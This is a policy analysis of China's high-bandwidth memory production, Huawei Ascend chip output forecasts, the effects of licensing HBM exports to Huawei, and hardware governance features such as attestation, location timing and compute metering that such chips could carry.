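Accounts of CXMT's progress during 2026 are hard to reconcile. In February, AI Frontiers said the company was making HBM comparable to Korean stacks from 2016, but guessed that Chinese factories would produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, mainly HBM3, enough for 600,000 AI chips. That chip count works only if "dies" means finished stacks, because 7 million single dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 76,000 chips.

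In June, Wang and colleagues reported that CXMT was still struggling to produce even eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and thought it might skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E. By late August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. The Investor reported that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it and could use it in products from 2027. In late October, Reuters reported that limited production would begin within two months. On 25 November, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

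Most of the later reports are compatible if "producing" in August meant making samples. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* refers to the stage between sampling and volume production, when a factory runs wafers before it has fully qualified the process. On this reading, CXMT sampled HBM3E over the summer, planned small commercial batches for the end of the year, and could reach volume production in 2027.

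That makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM look high. At four stacks a chip and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need about 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's, so CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks in the year. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. The chips counted for 2026 must therefore come from wafers that CXMT started by the end of July, when, according to Wang and colleagues, it was still having trouble with HBM3.

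CXMT could be supplying Huawei with HBM3 or a custom design without the sales standing out in its accounts. Its stock-market prospectus did not mention HBM, and about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. But 1.4 million stacks at $15 per gigabyte would bring in only about $500 million, a little over 1% of the $40 billion that the company earned in the first nine months of 2026.

XMC's contribution is even more doubtful. Since February 2024 it has been building a line to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it has produced anything. Without XMC, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would fall by about 12%. Without any Chinese HBM, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million chips to about 1.26 million, but it would lose three quarters of its 950DTs.

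### Forecasts to 2030 and what could hold them back

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to expand its HBM production much faster than its business as a whole:

| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

By 2028 CXMT would account for 12% of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1% in 2025. Its share of finished stacks would be smaller unless its yields caught up with its rivals'.

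Forecasts for 2030 are rougher. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026, or about 300,000 wafers a month. In its deliberately optimistic scenario, all Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would put HBM wafer capacity at 18 times the 2026 level. Some other estimates put China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. The optimistic scenario also needs other companies to join CXMT in making HBM, and the candidates are unconvincing so far. Fujian Jinhua makes older DDR4 memory, and the industry analyst Jim Handy doubts that the line SwaySure is building in Shenzhen could make HBM.

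Lithography is the best-known obstacle. Chinese companies can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns in fewer passes than older equipment. CXMT instead uses deep ultraviolet machines and prints each fine pattern in several steps, four in its newest process. The extra steps slow production and create more defects, but production is still possible, since Micron made a comparable generation of DRAM without EUV.

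CXMT also depends on foreign suppliers for much of its other equipment, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably stocked enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand output or move to newer generations. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also reports that CXMT faces import restrictions on critical equipment as it tries to expand.

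Most of the growth that Wang and colleagues forecast comes after that point, and it depends partly on allied governments. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover Lam's machines for etching vias but not Tokyo Electron's, and most of the bonding equipment is uncontrolled. If Washington put CXMT on the Entity List or persuaded Japan to restrict sales, the 2028 figure would probably be too high.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move into HBM slowly. DRAM is so scarce that the company had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and every wafer it moves to HBM costs it money. The forecast assumes that the Chinese government will push it to switch anyway. That seems likely given Beijing's priorities, and CXMT can afford it, having raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in its July share sale. A fall in ordinary memory prices would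 also push CXMT toward HBM, even without government pressure.

### How long foreign memory would be worth buying

Chinese buyers currently value fast memory very highly. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story published in The Standard in September, reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. The 950PR, which has the same compute dies, sold for just over 80,000 yuan (about $12,000). Memory presumably explains most of the $25,000 difference, though the 950DT price was a quote for a product not yet on sale and the cards may differ in other ways. Four smuggled stacks at $4,000 each would account for $16,000 of the difference.

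Legal imports at normal prices would be far cheaper, so Huawei has a strong reason to want them in 2026 and 2027. The same quantity would be worth much less by 2028. Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM to grow about ninefold between 2026 and 2028, so a shipment that would double Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 would add about 11% two years later. The offer would keep its value for longer if CXMT fell behind schedule.

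Foreign memory would still be better than Chinese memory after 2028. Epoch AI reads Huawei's plans as a bet that its suppliers will reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of that year, when the Korean companies will probably be well beyond HBM4. But Washington would be more reluctant to let China buy the newest generation, so the memory it offered might be no better than what CXMT could make. The best time for the exchange is therefore before CXMT's expansion, which probably means 2027.

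In 2026, HBM is a tighter limit on Huawei than the supply of compute dies from SMIC. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 950PRs, which have the same compute dies as the 950DT but no HBM. Turning them all into 950DTs would take at least 3 million HBM stacks but no more compute dies from SMIC.

Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's total output of computing power with what Huawei can produce using only Chinese HBM, and splits the gap into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. In 2028 it has 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main constraint is starting to shift from memory to chip performance, which SMIC's less advanced process limits.

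Even on these figures, memory is slightly the larger factor in 2028. It is clearly the larger factor if the comparison uses memory bandwidth instead of computing power, because Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte is then only 2.9. Per-chip performance also matters more for whether Huawei can catch Nvidia than for whether Huawei would want more HBM, since a weaker chip needs fast memory too.

SMIC's supply of compute dies is the least certain factor in Ascend production in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will still limit the number of Ascend chips that year, and warns that its forecasts are upper limits if compute dies or packaging run short first. Large HBM imports would make it more likely that dies would run short first. Once Huawei had enough HBM for every compute die SMIC could supply, more HBM would be of little use unless Huawei redesigned its chips to carry more memory.

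## How much computing power more memory would add

In 2026 Huawei can get more compute dies than it can equip with high-bandwidth memory. Large memory imports could make dies the limit instead, so an estimate of how much computing power China would gain has to count both.

### A worked example

Every copy of a given AI chip needs the same number of memory stacks and the same number of compute dies. The part that runs out first sets how many packages Huawei can assemble, and some of those packages fail:

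chips = min(stacks ÷ stacks per chip, compute dies ÷ dies per chip) × packaging yield

output in H100e = chips × H100e per chip

Suppose BIS licensed the sale of one million 24 GB stacks to Huawei. Each 96 GB Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so this would be enough memory for 250,000 packages, which would also need 500,000 compute dies. If 80% of the packages worked, Huawei would get 200,000 chips. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would add about 100,000 H100e. For scale, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

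The result is proportional to the packaging yield. At the 70% that AI Frontiers assumes, the same stacks make 175,000 chips, or about 88,000 H100e. The capacity of each stack doesn't affect the number of chips. Huawei also lists a 144 GB 950DT, which takes four 36 GB stacks and has the same speed, so a million of the larger stacks would also make 200,000 chips. If BIS set the limit in gigabytes, though, capacity would matter, because 24 million GB is enough for 250,000 packages of the smaller version but only about 167,000 of the larger one.

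Huawei could also put the stacks in the older 910C, which uses eight per chip. A million stacks would make 100,000 of these chips, or about 80,000 H100e. But many of the 910C's compute dies came from a stock of more than 2.9 million that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Another SemiAnalysis study, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), projected that this stock would run out by about mid-2026.

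### The gain in memory bandwidth

H100e ignores memory, so it understates the benefit of faster memory. The 200,000 chips in the example would have a combined memory bandwidth of 800,000 TB/s. An H100 has about 3.35 TB/s, so the gain equals the memory bandwidth of about 240,000 H100s, or 2.4 times the gain in computing power.

This estimate assumes HBM3E stacks, which deliver about 1,000 GB/s each. With ordinary HBM3, four stacks deliver 3.3 TB/s instead of 4 TB/s, and the gain falls to the equivalent of about 195,000 H100s.

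The two measures differ because computing power has improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. A chip that is years behind in computing power is therefore less far behind in bandwidth. Bandwidth is the better guide to what the exchange would be worth to a Chinese company that wants to answer many users at once, while the H100e figure is the better guide for training.

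### Upgrading chips instead of adding them

The example adds 100,000 H100e of computing power only if Huawei has 500,000 compute dies that it could not otherwise use. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same compute dies, so Huawei could instead put the imported stacks into chips that it would have sold as 950PRs. This would raise each chip's bandwidth from 1.6 to 4 TB/s but add no H100e. A million stacks used this way would upgrade 200,000 chips and add 480,000 TB/s, the bandwidth of about 143,000 H100s.

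Allowing for failed packages, Huawei could absorb about 3.75 million stacks before it ran out of 950PRs to convert in 2026.

Huawei probably wouldn't switch all its 950PR production to 950DTs, even if dies were short, because a data centre can use 950PRs to read prompts and 950DTs to write the answers. If Huawei had spare dies, it would do better to keep making 950PRs and add 950DTs. A quota of a million stacks could add anywhere from zero to 100,000 H100e, depending on how many of the 950DTs replace 950PRs.

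Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that the 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, several months early, and a 960PR in the third quarter. If the 960PR has slower memory like the 950PR, as its name suggests, Huawei will again have chips it could upgrade with faster memory.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. The table splits the H100e total by chip model, using published speeds. The split and the bandwidth figures are approximate calculations from Epoch AI's unit counts.

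| Chip | Units | H100e | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.4 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1.3 million TB/s |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.9 million TB/s |

Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, with 23 million H100e of computing power. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power, so the total computing power of its chips is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The share reaches 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

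A million stacks would add about 11% to Huawei's 2026 computing power and about 21% to its memory bandwidth if they all went into new chips.

The 910C accounts for less than a third of Huawei's 2026 units but almost 40% of their computing power, or 340,000 H100e. It depends on stockpiled foreign memory that will soon run out. Huawei would need about 3.4 million more HBM stacks a year to replace that computing power with 950DTs. A quota of that size in 2027 would offset the end of the stockpile without raising Huawei's output above its 2026 level.

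### Output with Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also models how many chips Huawei could make if its only HBM came from CXMT and the smaller XMC. It starts with SemiAnalysis's forecast of the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, applies yields to estimate the number of finished stacks, assigns Huawei a share of them, and divides the memory in that share by the memory in each chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba expand their chip production.

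Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make with domestic memory in 2026 depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's 2026 figure of 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and it allows for the five-month lag from wafer to chip. At 30,000 a month all year, CXMT would process 360,000 wafers. With a steady climb and the delay, only about 100,000 wafers end up in chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI says the two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's domestic-memory output for the year to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

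They probably explain much of the disagreement between forecasts. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory equals about 120,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or 200,000 H100e or slightly more. AI Frontiers' guess of 600,000 chips would be nearly 500,000 H100e if they are 910Cs. The lowest forecast best fits CXMT's slow progress.

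In the model, Huawei produces just under 1 million H100 equivalents of computing power a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output, up from just over 0.5% in 2026. Huawei's memory bandwidth rises from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or from 1.4% of Nvidia's total to 3.2%. Epoch AI's intervals are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia's computing output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

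These figures are smaller than China's real total because they leave out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units this year. They also leave out the HBM that CXMT sells to Huawei's Chinese rivals, which is about a third of the country's supply in 2028 under Epoch AI's assumptions.

Epoch AI has only a rough calculation for 2030. In its optimistic case for Chinese memory, HBM wafer capacity reaches 18 times the 2026 level and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

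### Ten times as much memory

In Epoch AI's most extreme scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, and its output rises from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this an implausibly large flow, worth more than $40 billion even at a very low price of $15 per gigabyte.

The case is more useful as an illustration of legal trade without a quota. Customs would no longer be an obstacle, but supplying that much memory would still be hard. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and Nvidia takes 44% of world output. Ten times Huawei's domestic supply would be about nine tenths of what Nvidia gets, or roughly 40% of world output. Korean and American memory makers would have to divert most of that from their current customers.

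A quota fixed in gigabytes would add fewer H100e in 2028 than in 2026, because Huawei's later chips apparently carry more memory for each unit of computing power. In the same case, more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte buys at least 2.7 billion GB and adds about 10 million H100e. That is less than 4 H100e per 1,000 GB, compared with about 5.3 for the 96 GB 950DT.

### Whether SMIC could make the dies

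Epoch AI's figure of 11 million H100e assumes that SMIC can supply a compute die for every stack. Estimating yield, which falls as dies get larger, gives a rough check on this assumption. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of good dies is *e*^(−*DA*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which gives a *D* of about 0.0026 per mm². At the same defect density, the 950's 400 mm² dies would have a yield of about 35%.

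A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size, of which about 50 would be good. Those 50 dies would make 25 packages, of which 20 would work, providing about 10 H100e in total. At that rate, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million 950s it plans for 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity on its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Huawei's current chips would therefore use less than a tenth of SMIC's 2026 capacity on those processes.

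The ten-times case is far more demanding. Huawei's main chip in 2028 will be the Ascend 960, which SMIC makes on the same process as the 950. The 960 is meant to be twice as fast as the 950 but needs about twice as much silicon, so a wafer still produces about 10 H100e. Making 11 million H100e would take 1.1 million wafers a year, or about 92,000 a month, which is more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity in the 2027 forecast. If SMIC raised its yield to 60%, Huawei would still need about 54,000 wafers a month, two thirds of that capacity.

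Huawei will have to share SMIC's capacity with other Chinese chip companies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that this limited capacity is a more immediate obstacle for Chinese AI chip companies than their ability to design chips. If Huawei got half of SMIC's 2027 capacity, it could make 4.8 million H100e a year at the lower yield and about 8 million at the higher one. That suggests unrestricted access to foreign memory would bring Huawei to perhaps 5–8% of Nvidia's 2028 output instead of 11%.

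Some reports suggest that SMIC is already the limit on Chinese AI chip production. According to *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Huawei has dropped plans to sell its new AI chips widely abroad because SMIC can't make enough for the Chinese market. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. Neither report settles the matter, because the 93.7% figure covers all of SMIC's factories, including the many that make older kinds of chip, and a shortage of HBM would also leave Huawei's customers waiting.

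Patel and colleagues make the best case that dies are not yet in short supply. They estimated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign memory. They also point out that in the 2025 trade talks China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for TSMC's services or better lithography machines. However, they made their forecast in September 2025, before the rush for SMIC's capacity that Liang and Li describe.

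The outlook for 2027 is worse. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he said, AI memory supply may match demand while computing chips remain scarce. His remarks appeared in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. SMIC benefits when customers fear a shortage, but Zhao's view matches Epoch AI's warning that compute dies could replace memory as the limit.

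Huawei can get more dies by moving SMIC wafers from its phone chips to Ascend chips, and it is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues cite reports that those factories together could eventually outproduce SMIC, which would make even the ten-times case possible. Nobody outside China seems to know how far along the factories are.

### Small, medium and unlimited quotas

The table compares three annual quotas of 24 GB HBM3E stacks with Huawei's expected output in 2026. The unlimited case assumes that SMIC gives Huawei 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies, the most that Patel and colleagues' baseline forecast required, at the 35% yield. All values in the table are rough calculations from the figures above.

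| Annual quota | Extra H100e if all stacks go into new chips | Extra H100e if Huawei upgrades 950PRs first | Extra bandwidth, new chips or upgrades first | Share of world HBM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 1 million stacks | 100,000 | 0 | 800,000 or 480,000 TB/s | under 1% |
| Medium: 5 million stacks | 500,000 | 125,000 | 4.0 or 2.8 million TB/s | about 4% |
| Unlimited: about 22 million stacks used | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 17 million TB/s | about 17% |

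The small quota would barely change the balance with Nvidia, since 100,000 H100e is about 0.4% of Nvidia's 2026 output. It would still be valuable to Huawei, because a million stacks is close to the 1.2 million it needs from Chinese suppliers to reach Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Using the quota would also take only about 800 SMIC wafers a month.

At five million stacks, the order in which Huawei uses the memory matters most. The quota raises Huawei's computing power by more than half if dies are plentiful, but by about 14% if they are scarce and most of the stacks go into upgrades. Bandwidth rises by at least 70% in either case. Washington would find it hard to predict which outcome a license would produce, because less is known about SMIC's output than about US memory makers' shipments.

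With no quota, Huawei's computing power would roughly triple and its memory bandwidth would rise more than fivefold. SMIC's production capacity would then limit Huawei's output, and Huawei could only stockpile any further HBM. That stockpile would protect Huawei if the licences ended, so Washington would lose most of its leverage.

These comparisons use the 950DT, but some of the memory delivered in 2027 would probably go into the 960DT. That chip would provide somewhat less computing power per gigabyte of memory, so the H100e columns are more likely to be too high than too low.

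### What other buyers would lose

HBM is scarce everywhere. Tom's Hardware reported in November that SK Hynix had told investors that changes in customers' orders showed "demand is indeed overwhelming supply". Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory on a future flagship chip partly because it can't get enough. Selling a stack to Huawei therefore probably means another buyer goes without one, at least until the memory makers add capacity.

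At the 2026 ratio in Epoch AI's comparison of computing power per gigabyte, diverting a million stacks would take about 270,000 H100e from Nvidia's customers and give China 100,000. The loss is a little over 1% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 the ratio is about nine to one, so the trade would take much more computing power from American buyers, even though each stack would add less to China's.

The two companies' chips have almost the same bandwidth per gigabyte of memory in 2026, so diverting memory moves capacity from one country to the other with little loss. By 2028 Nvidia is well ahead on this measure too.

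Nvidia's loss would probably be smaller than these ratios imply. In a shortage, it can put less memory on each chip, as it already plans to, which sacrifices some speed but keeps the number of chips up. Smaller chip designers have less bargaining power with the memory makers and would probably bear more of the shortage. Nvidia's newest chips use HBM4, so an offer of HBM3 would compete less directly with them, although the memory makers could otherwise use the same wafers for newer products.

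The use of memory in chips for China has already become a political issue with the H200, which the US government allows Nvidia to sell there only if the sales don't cause shortages for American customers. According to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote in January that the memory in chips bound for China was "an opportunity cost". Nvidia replied that it could fill every approved H200 order without affecting other customers. Memory makers would find it harder to make the same promise about stacks sold separately while they are turning orders away.

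### The effect on CXMT and SMIC

Legal imports would take some of CXMT's HBM business, and the main harm to the company would be lost manufacturing experience. Memory makers raise their yields by running wafers and correcting faults, and CXMT's HBM yields are still low. If Huawei, its main HBM customer, bought Korean stacks instead, CXMT would have fewer orders to learn from. The lost sales would barely affect its profit, which was 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, almost none of it from HBM.

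A slower CXMT would suit Washington because it would keep China dependent on the licences for longer. But a small quota probably wouldn't slow CXMT. It would still have orders from Huawei's rivals, and Beijing could limit memory imports to protect it, just as it has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Beijing also has good reason to keep paying for a domestic supply if BIS can revoke the licence at any time. Years of unlimited imports would be a greater threat to CXMT's plans.

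SMIC would gain from any quota that led Huawei to build more chips. It would sell more wafers when it is already raising prices, and get more practice making large dies. An insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

### Importing finished H200s instead

China could also get foreign memory by importing Nvidia's H200, which has the computing power of an H100 and six stacks of HBM3E that deliver 4.8 TB/s. Before packaging losses, a million stacks are enough for about 167,000 H200s, which provide 167,000 H100e and 800,000 TB/s of bandwidth, or for 950DTs that provide 1 million TB/s but only about 125,000 H100e.

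The H200 also comes with Nvidia's more mature software, and its compute dies are made in Taiwan. Every H200 that enters China therefore adds computing power, whereas HBM sold separately might only upgrade chips that China could already make with SMIC's dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent changes to US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Separate memory sales can't have a comparable effect, because the Ascend 950DT has half the computing power of an H100 whatever memory it carries.

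About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Their combined computing power equals 600,000 H100e, about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. To match that with 950DTs, Huawei would need about 6 million imported memory stacks.

Importing H200s and importing HBM have opposite effects on Huawei. AI Frontiers says the US government allowed H200 sales partly to give Chinese companies less reason to buy Huawei's chips, and that strict HBM controls are essential to that strategy. Looser controls would let Huawei make better chips and more of them. If the aim were only to give China a fixed amount of computing power in return for concessions, H200s would provide it with less memory and without strengthening a competitor. But the purpose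 of the exchange is to put governance features on the Ascend chips that China makes for itself, and H200s would not do that.

The H200 trade has also stalled. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive, so shipments may resume, but Beijing's restrictions would remain.

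The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Both sources now face closer scrutiny under the new US curbs, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If enforcement is strict, Chinese companies will depend more on Ascend chips, and Beijing will have more reason to trade for the memory they need.

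## What governance features an Ascend chip could carry

Nearly all governance features Washington could ask for on Ascend chips depend on attestation, a signed statement that a chip generates about itself.

### How attestation works

A chip with attestation signs messages using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The process has four steps:

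1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into one-time fuses on the chip. The key never leaves the chip, and the maker adds the matching public key to a list.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this measured start-up. Many chips also have secure start-up, which means they refuse to run firmware that the maker has not signed.
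3. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hash and its own identity. Because the number is new each time, the chip's operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the list of known public keys, and the hash against a list of approved firmware.

Nvidia already sells chips that do this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer checks one report from the server's main processor and another from the Nvidia chip. The chip releases the keys protecting the customer's data only after the checks succeed. The customer has to trust Nvidia, because the whole process depends on Nvidia's keys, but not the cloud company that owns the machine.

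A valid report shows only that a listed key signed it and that the chip started with approved firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is or what it is calculating, and it provides no information about chips that never respond. To support other claims, designers add a function such as a counter to the approved firmware, and the chip signs the result, which the verifier believes because it trusts the firmware.

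### Five claims, from easiest to hardest

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working versions, "near-term" ones need only engineering, "requires R&D" ones are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are those nobody has a clear way to build. The ratings draw mostly on Nvidia's chips, so they are probably too favorable for Ascend.

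| Claim | How a verifier could check it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Attestation and a register of chips | Near-term with commercial security functions; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Location | Timing a chip's signed replies to trusted servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Size of the connected cluster | Encrypted links between approved chips | No rating for the check itself; limits built into chips are speculative |
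| Computation used | A meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Type of workload | Patterns in power, network and memory use, or attested software | Patterns are deployable if the operator cooperates; attested software requires R&D |

Identity is the easiest feature to provide because it needs little beyond attestation. Some other ways of identifying a chip don't need the maker's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to recognise a rented chip from a physical fingerprint of its die. The method works only when the machine's owner cooperates, so it would be of little use against an owner who wanted to cheat.

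Checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 300 km × *t* ÷ 2

A reply in 2 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 km of the server. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near, because the operator can't make the signal travel faster. The operator can add delay, though, so a slow reply is no evidence that the chip is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider the method highly effective and not invasive, and think exporters or regulators could introduce it in about a year. They note that it gives little information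 about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Locating chips by their response time suits exported Nvidia chips better than Ascend chips. For an Nvidia chip sold to Malaysia, Washington wants to know whether it has moved to China. An Ascend chip would be in China legally, so it would be more useful to know which building it was in. A 300 km radius around Shanghai includes Hangzhou and Nanjing. A trusted server near each data centre would shrink the radius, but signing delays would then matter more, because each millisecond a chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 km to the calculated distance. Timing could show that declared chips had stayed in their region, but it would take inspectors or a trusted device on the site to show that they had stayed in their data centre.

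The size of a cluster matters because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data quickly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, so that only chips with the right keys can join a cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a procedure for this. The operator declares which chips will communicate, and a trusted processor beside each chip creates a random key and sends it only to the approved chips, so the number of approved chips sets the size of the cluster.

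Part of this exists already. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt the fast links between them, a feature Ansari listed in April as still missing from Nvidia's attested systems. But cluster size is becoming a weaker guide to what a cluster can do. Ansari reports that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

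To report how much computation it has done, a chip needs a counter that its owner can't reset. Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100, but Ansari thinks they would need more once engineers add protection against physical attacks. The second puts one processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The third and cheapest reuses the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined owner.

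The type of workload is the hardest claim to check if the operator is trying to hide it. Software that examines power, network and memory records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to evade it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that users might disguise a banned workload as a permitted one. Because prefill resembles training, the 950PR would probably be harder to classify than the 950DT.

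Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If Huawei started in January 2027, the first chips with meters would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. By then, CXMT may have closed much of the memory gap. In 2027, when the memory is worth most to Huawei, Washington could realistically ask for identity and location features, plus power readings from each data centre as a rough check on computation.

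### What Ascend chips already have

The best public evidence comes from *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research project by Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. The team worked on the Ascend 910A, an early model with 32 GB of HBM. That chip has a secret key in its fuses and a small security module that protects the key. At start-up, its control processor measures the firmware and checks that Huawei signed it.

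The team used these functions to protect customers from the cloud company that runs the chip. A customer agrees on an encryption key with the chip and sends its model and data in encrypted form. Before decrypting them, the chip blocks the server from the part of the chip's memory that holds them. It also checks that it is about to run the programs the model's owner supplied, in the right order. This required changes only to firmware and software, and slowed a model of 8 billion weights by 0.028% and a much smaller one by 0.91%.

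The check on programs could be the start of a workload claim. A chip that can confirm it is running a particular set of programs could in principle sign a statement saying so for an inspector. The inspector would still need to know what those programs do, and Ascend-CC disguises some of that information to keep the model's design secret.

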